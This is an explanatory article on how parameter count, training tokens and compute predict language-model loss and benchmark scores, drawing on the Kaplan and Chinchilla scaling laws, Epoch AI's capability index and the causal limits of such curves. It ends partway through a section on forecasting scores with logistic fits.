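# Model size, compute and data as predictors of what AI models can do

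## What does a capability curve plot?

A capability curve plots the performance of AI models against the resources used to make them. The vertical axis shows a score, usually the share of questions a model answers correctly on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers). The horizontal axis shows scale, measured by the size of the model, the amount of text it was trained on, or the amount of computation used in training. Companies use these curves to plan training runs, and lawmakers have set legal thresholds based on scale.

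A typical example from the research institute Epoch AI is *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025). It plots scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, against the compute used to train each model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Each point is one model. Meta's Llama 2-70B is at 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP and 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Llama 3-70B is at 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 38%, and Llama 3.1-405B is at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 51%. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ looks as wide as the step from 10²³ to 10²⁴, though it adds ten times as many operations. Denain found that most models below 10²⁴ FLOP struggled to beat chance. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points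 with every tenfold increase in compute.

The points scatter widely around that trend. In Epoch AI's data, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while DeepSeek-V2, released eleven months later, scored 42% with about a twentieth of that compute. Denain attributes gaps of this kind to better training methods. Other outliers have more trivial causes. Yi-1.5-34B scored 6%, far worse than guessing, which usually happens when a model fails to follow the answer format.

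The horizontal positions are uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4's compute runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI's o1-preview has the highest GPQA Diamond score in the data table, 70%, but it cannot be plotted because it has no compute estimate. The curve covers only models whose makers disclosed enough for outsiders to estimate their compute, and Denain warns that many of the top performers are missing.

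### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. In pretraining, the first phase of training, the model processes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. D is the number of tokens the model processes during pretraining, counting repeated text each time it appears.

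Training compute, C, follows from N and D by a rule of thumb that goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Take one parameter and one token. To make a prediction (the forward pass), the model multiplies the parameter by a number that depends on the preceding text and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations, so the forward pass costs about 2N operations per token. The training procedure then has to find out how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass). It needs one multiplication and addition to carry the error signal back to the layer below and another to get the parameter's own correction, so this costs about 4N. The total is 6N per token, and for the whole run

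C ≈ 6ND.

GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine doing 10¹⁵ operations every second would take ten years to do that many.

The rule leaves out the compute used to relate each token to earlier ones in the passage, which grows with the length of the passage but is usually a small share of the total. For a model with 48 layers, a width of 1,600 and passages of 1,024 tokens, the fuller formula in Kaplan and colleagues adds about 5%. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token, N has to be the number of active parameters. Epoch AI's figure for DBRX is 6 × 36 billion active parameters × 12 trillion tokens, or 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

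Another way to estimate C is to multiply the chip-hours used by the chip's peak speed and by the fraction of that speed the run achieved. For Llama 3-70B, the 6ND rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the hardware method gives 9.8 × 10²⁴, and Epoch AI took the geometric mean. The difference between the two estimates matters little on a logarithmic axis, because it moves the point by a fifth of a tenfold step, which corresponds to about two points of accuracy on Denain's trend.

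These figures largely leave out the computation used in post-training and inference. Post-training is everything that happens to a model after pretraining, including fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the training procedure rewards good outputs. Epoch AI tested the chat version of Llama 2-70B, which had been post-trained, but the FLOP estimate beside its score covers only pretraining. Inference compute is what a model uses while answering, roughly 2N operations for each token it processes or writes. Epoch AI's prompt told every model to think step by step, and a model that writes ten times as much reasoning before its answer uses about ten times as much inference compute without moving along the horizontal axis. This omission has become more serious over time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift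 in the field's emphasis from training to inference.

### Pretraining loss and perplexity

Researchers who first studied scale systematically did not put benchmark scores on the vertical axis. They plotted pretraining loss, the quantity that pretraining itself drives down. To measure it, take text that the model did not train on. At each position, look up the probability p that the model gave to the token that really followed, and take the negative logarithm. The loss is the average over all n positions:

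L = −(1/n) Σ log p.

*Large Language Models* (Douglas, 2023) calls cross-entropy the standard measure of how well a language model's probabilities match a body of text. Its unit is the nat when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats, while one that had learned nothing and gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257 would have a loss of 10.8.

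Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^L. The two models just described have perplexities of 2 and 50,257, equivalent to a random choice among that many equally likely tokens at each step. Loss and perplexity both depend on the test text and on how it is split into tokens, so a model with a loss of 1.9 at one laboratory is not necessarily better than one with a loss of 2.0 at another.

### Two scaling laws

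A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or sometimes task performance, to scale. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers) on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss fell as a power of each measure of scale, provided that the other two were not holding the model back:

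- L ∝ N^−0.076 for parameters,
- L ∝ D^−0.095 for the size of the dataset,
- L ∝ C^−0.050 for compute, if the budget is well spent.

A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and some of these lines stayed straight over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponents are small, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. Within reasonable limits, it hardly mattered whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide.

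These formulas have no floor: with enough scale the loss would reach zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that it could not, because text is never fully predictable. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the floor in. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists the constants as E = 1.693, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849.

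Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla to compare with Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as many tokens, using roughly the same compute.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
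| Floor, E | 1.693 | 1.693 |
| Parameter penalty, A/N^α | 0.053 | 0.085 |
| Token penalty, B/D^β | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| Loss from the formula | 1.967 | 1.920 |

Gopher's token penalty was four times its parameter penalty. Its makers had bought a bigger model than the text they gave it could justify.

The formula works only within a limited range. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that its predicted loss goes to infinity as the data shrink, whereas a model that has learned nothing should have the loss of blind guessing. The formula also can't represent overfitting, where a model too large for its data memorises them and does worse on new text, and it counts a token seen for the fifth time the same as a new one. Their replacement keeps the first two penalties, adds a third that grows with N and shrinks with the number of distinct tokens, and caps the total at the blind-guessing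 loss. It had the lowest median error in 16 of 18 tests of extrapolation to larger runs or datasets. They note that any such fit still holds only for one family of models, one kind of data and one training recipe.

### How to split a fixed budget

Since C is about 6ND, a laboratory with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using fewer tokens. Compute-optimal training uses the split that gives the lowest loss. In the Hoffmann formula, this is where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At that point, shifting one percent from tokens to parameters would lower the parameter term of the loss as much as it raised the data term. The best N therefore grows as C^a, with a = β/(α + β), and the best D as C^(1−a).

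The two groups estimated very different values of a. Kaplan and colleagues put it at 0.73 and concluded that extra compute should go mainly into larger models. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. GPT-3 and several of its successors followed this pattern, growing in size while staying near 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways. They took the best model at each point along many training curves (0.50), found the model size with the lowest loss at each of nine fixed compute budgets (0.49), and used the formula above (0.46). All three estimates imply that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly three each for a tenfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this advice with Chinchilla, which used 20 tokens per parameter and beat Gopher on a wide range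 of tasks.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the earlier result came from the learning rate, the size of the adjustments during training. Training usually ends with a gradual reduction of this rate, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed schedule for runs of every length. The suspicion turned out to be mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, rebuilt the Kaplan experiment and then changed one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets the results were:

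| Set-up in Porian and colleagues | Exponent a | Best tokens per parameter, range over budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Also match the learning-rate reduction to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no reduction | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

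(The starting value is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had already adjusted a raw figure of 0.88 to allow for their batch size, the amount of text behind each adjustment of the parameters.)

The errors all distorted the results at small scales. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the compute of the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities over the vocabulary. This understates total compute by roughly 10% for the larger models in the study by Porian and colleagues, but by roughly 90% for the smallest. The warmup, the initial period when the learning rate climbs to its full value, lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than some small models should have trained in total. Those models needed extra tokens to get past it, so the best number of tokens looked high at small compute budgets and seemed to grow slowly as the budget increased.

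Pearce and Song attribute more of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. They used the Hoffmann formula to generate artificial training curves over the range of sizes Kaplan and colleagues had used. When they left out the embedding parameters, as Kaplan and colleagues had, they recovered an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five small models, which gave 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. They found that training schedules made little difference, but their largest model had 4.6 million parameters, against 901 million in Porian and colleagues, so the latter's evidence on training settings is stronger. Both papers support the near-equal split. Leaving out the embedding parameters, which is harmless in a large model, combined with a few settings that suited only large runs, led the industry towards oversized models for about two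 years.

### From loss to a task score

Both laws predict loss, but people use language models for downstream tasks, which are tasks other than next-token prediction itself. Benchmarks measure how well a trained model does on such tasks. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss 0.047 nats lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. The formula does not convert a difference in loss into a difference in benchmark score.

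The conversion from loss to score can be very uneven. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of compute and then climbed. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, with the 13-billion-parameter model. For six such tasks, they also measured the cross-entropy of the correct answers and found that it improved even among the small models whose scores were flat. These models were assigning more probability to the right answer as scale increased, but not yet enough to give that answer. Predicting a score from scale therefore takes two steps, from scale to loss and from loss to score, and the original scaling laws cover only the first.

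### One scale for many benchmarks

Most benchmarks can serve as the vertical axis for only a few years or even months, because a benchmark is informative only while models' scores are neither very low nor near perfect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to combine many short-lived benchmarks into a single scale that covers a longer period, and Epoch AI publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

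The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model m gets one number for its capability, c. Each benchmark b gets a difficulty, d, and a slope, s. The expected score is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of the difference between capability and difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d))).

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The curve flattens towards 100% far above that point and towards zero far below it. The slope sets how sharply the score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model at 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same two models should score 25% and 72%.

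A fitting procedure chooses all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the curves best match the observed scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared because other models link their tests. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice results so that random guessing counts as zero, and it uses a model's best score if the model was run at several levels of thinking effort. An ECI value therefore reflects generous inference compute as well as training. A revision, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates to 4 November 2026, made the fit Bayesian, so it now gives a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best guess.

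The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Only differences are meaningful, and the scale is designed so that a ten-point gain counts the same anywhere on it. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index was launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, measured in human working time.

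The fit uses no information about compute or release dates, so a trend in a graph of ECI against training compute is a finding, not something the method built in. The method does assume that one number can sum up a model, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. Two models with the same ECI can be good at different things. Claude models did better than their ECI implied on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, but several did worse than implied on GeoBench, a test that involves images, where Gemini models did better than predicted.

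## Why do size, compute and data rise together?

Wei and colleagues plotted emergent abilities against training compute and then against the number of parameters. The curves had similar shapes because most families of dense models (models that use all their parameters on every token) had increased compute roughly in proportion to parameters. They didn't plot abilities against training data because many families use the same amount of data for every model size, so a family's points would all have fallen on one vertical line. They think no single measure captures every aspect of scale, and that it may be wise to treat emergence as a function of many correlated variables.

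According to *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind trained each of the six models in its Gopher family on 300 billion tokens, although they ranged from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. Besides GPT-3, Hoffmann and colleagues list Jurassic-1 at 300 billion tokens, Megatron-Turing NLG at 270 billion and LaMDA at 168 billion. Across these four models and the largest Gopher model, parameter counts vary by a factor of 3.9, but token counts vary by a factor of only 1.8.

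### The arithmetic

Taking logarithms of C ≈ 6ND gives

log C = log 6 + log N + log D.

Any two of the three measures therefore determine the third. If a developer also chooses N and D by a rule, only one quantity can vary freely. Two common rules are to train every model on 300 billion tokens, or on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters (N) | Compute if D = 300 billion | Compute if D = 20N |
|---|---|---|
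| 1 billion | 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| 10 billion | 1.8 × 10²² FLOP | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| 100 billion | 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Plotted against N on logarithmic axes, both columns are exactly straight lines. The slope is 1 for the fixed-token line and 2 for the 20-to-1 line.

Suppose a benchmark score follows s + a log N + b log D. In the fixed-token family, log D never changes, so a researcher can estimate a but not b. In the 20-to-1 family, log D is log N plus a constant, so the score rises by a + b for each unit of log N, and the researcher can estimate only that sum. The values a = 10 and b = 0 fit exactly as well as a = 0 and b = 10. Training more models at the same ratio makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't separate a from b.

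Here are three invented formulas for a score in percent:

- size only: 20 + 10 log₁₀(N / 10⁹)
- tokens only: 20 + 10 log₁₀(D / (2 × 10¹⁰))
- compute only: 20 + 5 log₁₀(C / (1.2 × 10²⁰))

| Model | Size only | Tokens only | Compute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 40 | 40 | 40 |
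| 10 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 30 | 40 | 35 |

The first three models have the same 20-to-1 ratio, so no amount of testing on them could show which formula is right. The last model has a different ratio, and the formulas' predictions for it differ by up to ten points. A developer deciding whether to train a 10-billion-parameter model for ten times as long would need to know which formula to trust.

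### Real scaling laws have the same problem

The Hoffmann formula for loss has separate terms for parameters and tokens, each with its own exponent, so one might hope that the curvature would tell them apart. It barely does, as Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show. If every model gets k tokens per parameter, D = kN and the formula becomes

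L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β.

If α and β were equal, the last two terms would merge into (A + B/k^α)/N^α, and only the combined coefficient could be measured. The fitted exponents, about 0.34 and 0.28, are so close that the two terms have almost the same shape. For the model sizes that Kricheli and colleagues used, the confidence interval for A is on the order of 10,000 times as wide as the interval for the combined coefficient.

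They also tested what this does to predictions, with about 1,900 small models of 5 to 77 million parameters. One set of runs used twelve ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other was a grid of ten model sizes by twelve dataset sizes. They fitted four scaling laws to each set and used them to predict the loss of the same held-out models. The laws fitted to the grid had the lower error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons.

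For held-out models outside the narrow band of ratios, laws fitted to the grid predicted better than laws fitted to the band 98.7% of the time. For models a little further along the band, they did so 72.1% of the time, and on two of the five text collections the two were about even. A law fitted to a narrow band can still predict well further along that band, but it is much less reliable for deciding how to split a compute budget between model size and data. On Wikipedia text, the band implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36, where C is compute, while the grid implied C^0.68.

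These are tiny models, and the practical advantage may not carry over to big ones. Kricheli and colleagues compared grid-like and line-like subsets of the same size from ten public collections of training runs, some with much larger models, and the grid-like subsets did better only about half the time. The algebra does not depend on model size, though. They also checked whether 24 published scaling studies had enough variety in tokens per parameter, and 13 fell short, most by less than a factor of four. The Hoffmann study easily had enough, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. For new studies, Kricheli and colleagues suggest splitting the runs between two widely separated ratios, such as 20 and 400.

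### Gopher against Chinchilla

The best-known pair of large models off the usual line is Gopher and Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained with similar compute.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
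| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2% | 80.8% |

The invented size-only formula would put Chinchilla six points below Gopher, and the compute-only formula would make them almost equal. Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU, so neither parameters nor compute alone is enough to predict the score. Training on more tokens helped here because Gopher was short of tokens in particular. A small model already trained on plenty of text would gain more from extra parameters than from extra tokens, so tokens aren't all that matters either.

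Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher also varied a lot between tasks. It scored more than ten points higher on RACE-h but less than two points higher on HellaSwag, and it did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. A single trade-off between parameters and training tokens would not fit all of these results.

The comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla is also not perfectly controlled. Hoffmann and colleagues changed the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), modified the tokenizer, slightly altered the mix of text and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In a separate test on a model with 680 million parameters, the new optimizer beat the old one, so it may account for some of the 7.6 points. The two models' training compute is only approximately equal, and Gopher's total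 depends on how it is counted. It is 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule, 5.76 × 10²³ by Rae and colleagues' count and 6.3 × 10²³ by a fuller count in the Chinchilla paper. Chinchilla was also trained on four times as much text, which makes it more likely to have seen the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put less weight on its lead in predicting text and more on benchmarks such as MMLU, where they thought this was less of a concern.

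### Equal-compute sweeps

An equal-compute sweep gives stronger evidence than a comparison of two models. Researchers fix a compute budget and train models of many sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allows. Hoffmann and colleagues did this at nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget, the final loss was lowest at an intermediate model size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones were trained on too few tokens.

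Compute is constant within a sweep, so it cannot explain any of the differences between runs. But data (D) always falls as model size (N) rises, so one sweep shows only the net effect of exchanging one for the other. Separating their effects requires several sweeps at different compute budgets, so that N and D can vary independently.

The Hoffmann formula gives a rough idea of how much loss can differ between models trained with the same compute. Each row below uses Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The last column is the share of that budget that a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need to reach the same loss.

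| Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Share of budget needed at 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 trillion | 1.953 | about 40% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.920 | 100% |
| 700 billion | 140 billion | 2.006 | about 12% |

All three models would appear at the same point on a compute axis. The 7-billion-parameter row is an extrapolation, because its 2,000 tokens per parameter are far more than in any of the runs used to fit the formula.

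Hoffmann and colleagues also tested their rule against that of Kaplan and colleagues. At 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan's rule recommended a model of about 4.7 billion parameters and Hoffmann's about 2.9 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained one model close to each size, with the same ratio of depth to width, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. Further sets of training runs showed that the best model size grew with compute with an exponent of 0.50 on web text and 0.53 on computer code. Both are close to the 0.49 from the main dataset, so the near-equal split between model size and data is not specific to that dataset.

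These sweeps measured loss, but the same method works for tasks. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) compares how data size and model size affect the performance of brain-scan models on downstream tasks at twelve matched levels of compute. It found no task where model size had the larger effect, and for six tasks the uncertainty was too large to favour either. The compute budgets were below 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result is weak evidence about large language models, but the design would suit them.

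### Over-training, experts and repeated text

Commercial practice has also weakened the link between the three measures. Van Duijn and colleagues stress that twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use also has to pay for inference, which costs more for larger models, so it is often worth over-training a smaller model, that is, training it on more tokens than this ratio suggests. The 7-billion-parameter model in the table above would cost a tenth as much to run as the 70-billion one, for a slightly higher loss.

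Meta's Llama 2-70B and Llama 3-70B both have about 70 billion parameters, but Llama 2 trained on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, or more than 200 per parameter, as estimated from Epoch AI's compute figures. A plot against parameters would put both models at the same horizontal position, so Llama 3's 13-point lead on GPQA Diamond would look like noise. Comparing them does not isolate the effect of the extra tokens, however, because Llama 3 also benefited from whatever else Meta had learned in between.

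A family of models trained on the same number of tokens can also include over-trained models unintentionally. The smallest Gopher model had about 6,800 training tokens per parameter, and the largest had 1.1. A curve through that family therefore compares small models that had far more text than they could use well with a large one that had far too little.

Mixture-of-experts models can add parameters without a proportional increase in compute. Such a model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a routing component sends each token to only a few of them. For example, a model with 10 billion shared parameters and eight experts of 10 billion each has 90 billion parameters in total. If each token uses two experts, only 30 billion parameters are active for that token. Training the model on a trillion tokens then takes about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and using the total parameter count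 in the 6ND rule instead of the active count would triple the estimate.

It isn't obvious whether a size axis should show active or total parameters. Active parameters determine how much compute the model takes to run, while total parameters limit how much it can store. Hoffmann and colleagues mention a mixture-of-experts model with 1.7 trillion parameters, six times as many as Gopher, but that doesn't make it six times the scale. They also cite evidence that adding experts helps less as models get larger. A dense model and a mixture-of-experts model with the same parameter count aren't equivalent, so a plot that includes both needs a label showing which count it uses.

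Training on the same text twice doubles D, and with it the compute, but adds no new information. In the formula that Bryant and Liu propose, extra passes reduce the penalty for too little training, but only new examples reduce the penalty for overfitting. So for a fixed amount of data there is a best model size, and larger models do worse even with unlimited compute. In their test on handwritten digits, using 60,000 images, performance got worse once the network grew beyond about 250,000 parameters.

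Chinchilla's training data included little repetition. DeepMind went through its main web collection 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times, but did not get through all of its books, news or code even once. Bryant and Liu note that leading developers are now starting to reuse text as the supply of fresh text runs short. As they do, token counts will become a weaker guide to how much distinct text a model has learned from.

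### Comparing models from different developers

Most capability plots mix models from many families. This reduces the collinearity between size, compute and data, because families differ in their tokens per parameter. But families also differ in other ways that can affect capability.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tests 41 open models on whether they can track what a character in a story wrongly believes. A regression on the logarithms of parameter and training token counts, plus whether the model had been tuned to follow instructions, explained 44% of the variation in accuracy. Only parameters had a statistically significant effect, about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase, though the best model had 13 billion parameters, less than half as many as the largest. Training data may still matter for the task. Its effect would be hard to detect if token counts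 differed little within model families, or differed mostly between families that also differ in other ways.

Release date is a more serious problem, because for years newer models had both more compute and better training methods. Suppose compute adds 6 points for each tenfold increase, better methods add 4 points a year, and developers multiply their compute by ten every 18 months. A plot that ignores dates will show 6 + 4 × 1.5 = 12 points per tenfold increase. Those inputs are invented, but Denain found the same slope on GPQA Diamond, and we can't tell from that plot how much of the slope is due to compute.

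The bias can also make compute look less useful than it is. This happens when a plot ignores dates and newer, better models use less compute than older ones. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and lead author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them much less.

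A company that can afford a large training run can usually also afford better engineers, more experiments and cleaner data, all of which raise scores. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) adjusts for developer and release period across 809 models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives each model family its own set of underlying abilities, alongside size and tokens. This accounts for whatever differs between families but stays constant within each one, though it does not identify what those differences are. The paper leaves data mixture and post-training for later work.

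A large sample can also contain fewer independent data points than its size suggests. Mertens and colleagues found training-token counts for 211 base models, which account for 770 entries on the public leaderboard they used because people had fine-tuned and resubmitted the same base models many times. Several entries from one base model provide very little independent evidence about the effect of its pretraining compute.

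### Errors in the horizontal position

The compute figures for many important models are estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models, grades compute, parameter and dataset size figures by confidence. A "confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the truth nine times out of ten, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. *Estimation* uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, although Denain's data give a much narrower interval for that model.

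Random errors of this kind flatten a curve because they spread the points sideways without changing their heights. The estimated slope shrinks to the true slope times V/(V + e), where V is the variance of the true log compute and e is the variance of the errors. If the true values have a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the estimated slope would be about 92% of the true slope with "confident" figures, 73% with "likely" ones and 55% with "speculative" ones. Errors also cause regressions to attribute part of one variable's effect to another that is correlated with it. Developers of open models nearly always publish the parameter count but often leave out the token count, so a regression that includes both will tend to attribute part of the effect of tokens to parameters.

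Some errors are systematic. When Epoch AI has little other information about a model, it estimates the model's compute from its benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models with similar scores used. Plotting these estimates against benchmark scores would be circular, and Epoch AI labels them so that users can leave them out.

Mertens and colleagues' figure of a nearly 5,000-fold growth in the compute of top models depends on a single estimate for GPT-4.5, which is probably several times too high. The estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10²⁷, came from a website, lifearchitect.ai, which they relied on for large proprietary models. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst whom Transformer interviewed, estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips for about three months, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 in total at the start of 2025. Four times as much computation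 in the same time would have needed more chips than OpenAI had. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the website's estimates and still found scaling to be the main source of progress at the frontier.

### What a causal claim would need

People often say that scale causes capability, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) builds this assumption into a statistical model. The abilities inferred from benchmark scores seemed to be stand-ins for model size, so the paper treats the logarithm of the parameter count as a cause of those abilities. It correctly notes in a footnote that the model does not allow causal inference. The model assumes that size affects ability and does not test this.

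A developer can't increase a dense model's training compute while keeping both its parameter count and its number of training tokens fixed. The extra compute goes into training a larger model or training on more tokens. To be testable, the claim that more compute improves performance must therefore specify which of these changes and which stays the same, and whether any extra tokens are new or repeated.

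The comparison has to hold the source of the data, the architecture and the post-training constant. Researchers should tune each model equally well rather than give every model the same training settings, since a setting that suits a large model can handicap a small one, as Porian and colleagues found with the warmup. In the Gopher family, settings changed along with size: the peak learning rate fell from 6 × 10⁻⁴ in the smallest models to 4 × 10⁻⁵ in the largest, and the two largest stored their parameters at lower precision, which Rae and colleagues later found had reduced performance somewhat. Finally, the runs need to cover a range of sizes and token counts that do not all fall on a single line, and the researchers need to measure both the loss and performance on the tasks the claim is about.

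The Chinchilla paper's sweeps come close to this standard for loss, but the largest used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and Llama 3.1-405B used more than ten thousand times as much. The paper had only two comparable runs for benchmark scores at larger scale. Causal claims about the biggest models therefore rest on extrapolation from small experiments, supported by uncontrolled comparisons.

Forecasters often don't need a causal claim. If developers keep scaling models in the same way, parameters, tokens and compute will keep rising together, and any of them can be used to predict scores. The predictions fail when developers change how they scale. In early 2022, a forecaster could have plotted scores against parameters for models that had all trained on about 300 billion tokens. That curve would have placed a 70-billion-parameter model well below Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, but Chinchilla, a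 model of that smaller size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed Gopher.

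## How are benchmark scores predicted from scale?

A developer can forecast a large model's benchmark score from a series of smaller models, provided it scales them all in the same way. This is useful because few developers can afford to repeat a very large training run that disappoints. Developers also use these forecasts to choose training data, and OpenAI has argued that knowing a model's abilities in advance helps with decisions about safety and deployment. Some methods fit a single curve from compute to score, while others first predict the model's loss and then convert it into a score.

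### Straight from compute to score

A benchmark score can't follow a straight line forever, because it can't go above 100%. The usual solution is a sigmoid, the same S-shaped curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. Rescale the score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1, call the result p, and assume

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b log C.

Suppose the benchmark score p is 10% at 10²² FLOP and 30% at 10²³. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise from −2.20 to −0.85, so every tenfold increase in compute adds 1.35. The logistic curve then predicts 62% at 10²⁴ and 86% at 10²⁵. A straight line through the same two points would give 50% and 70%, and would pass 100% before 10²⁷.

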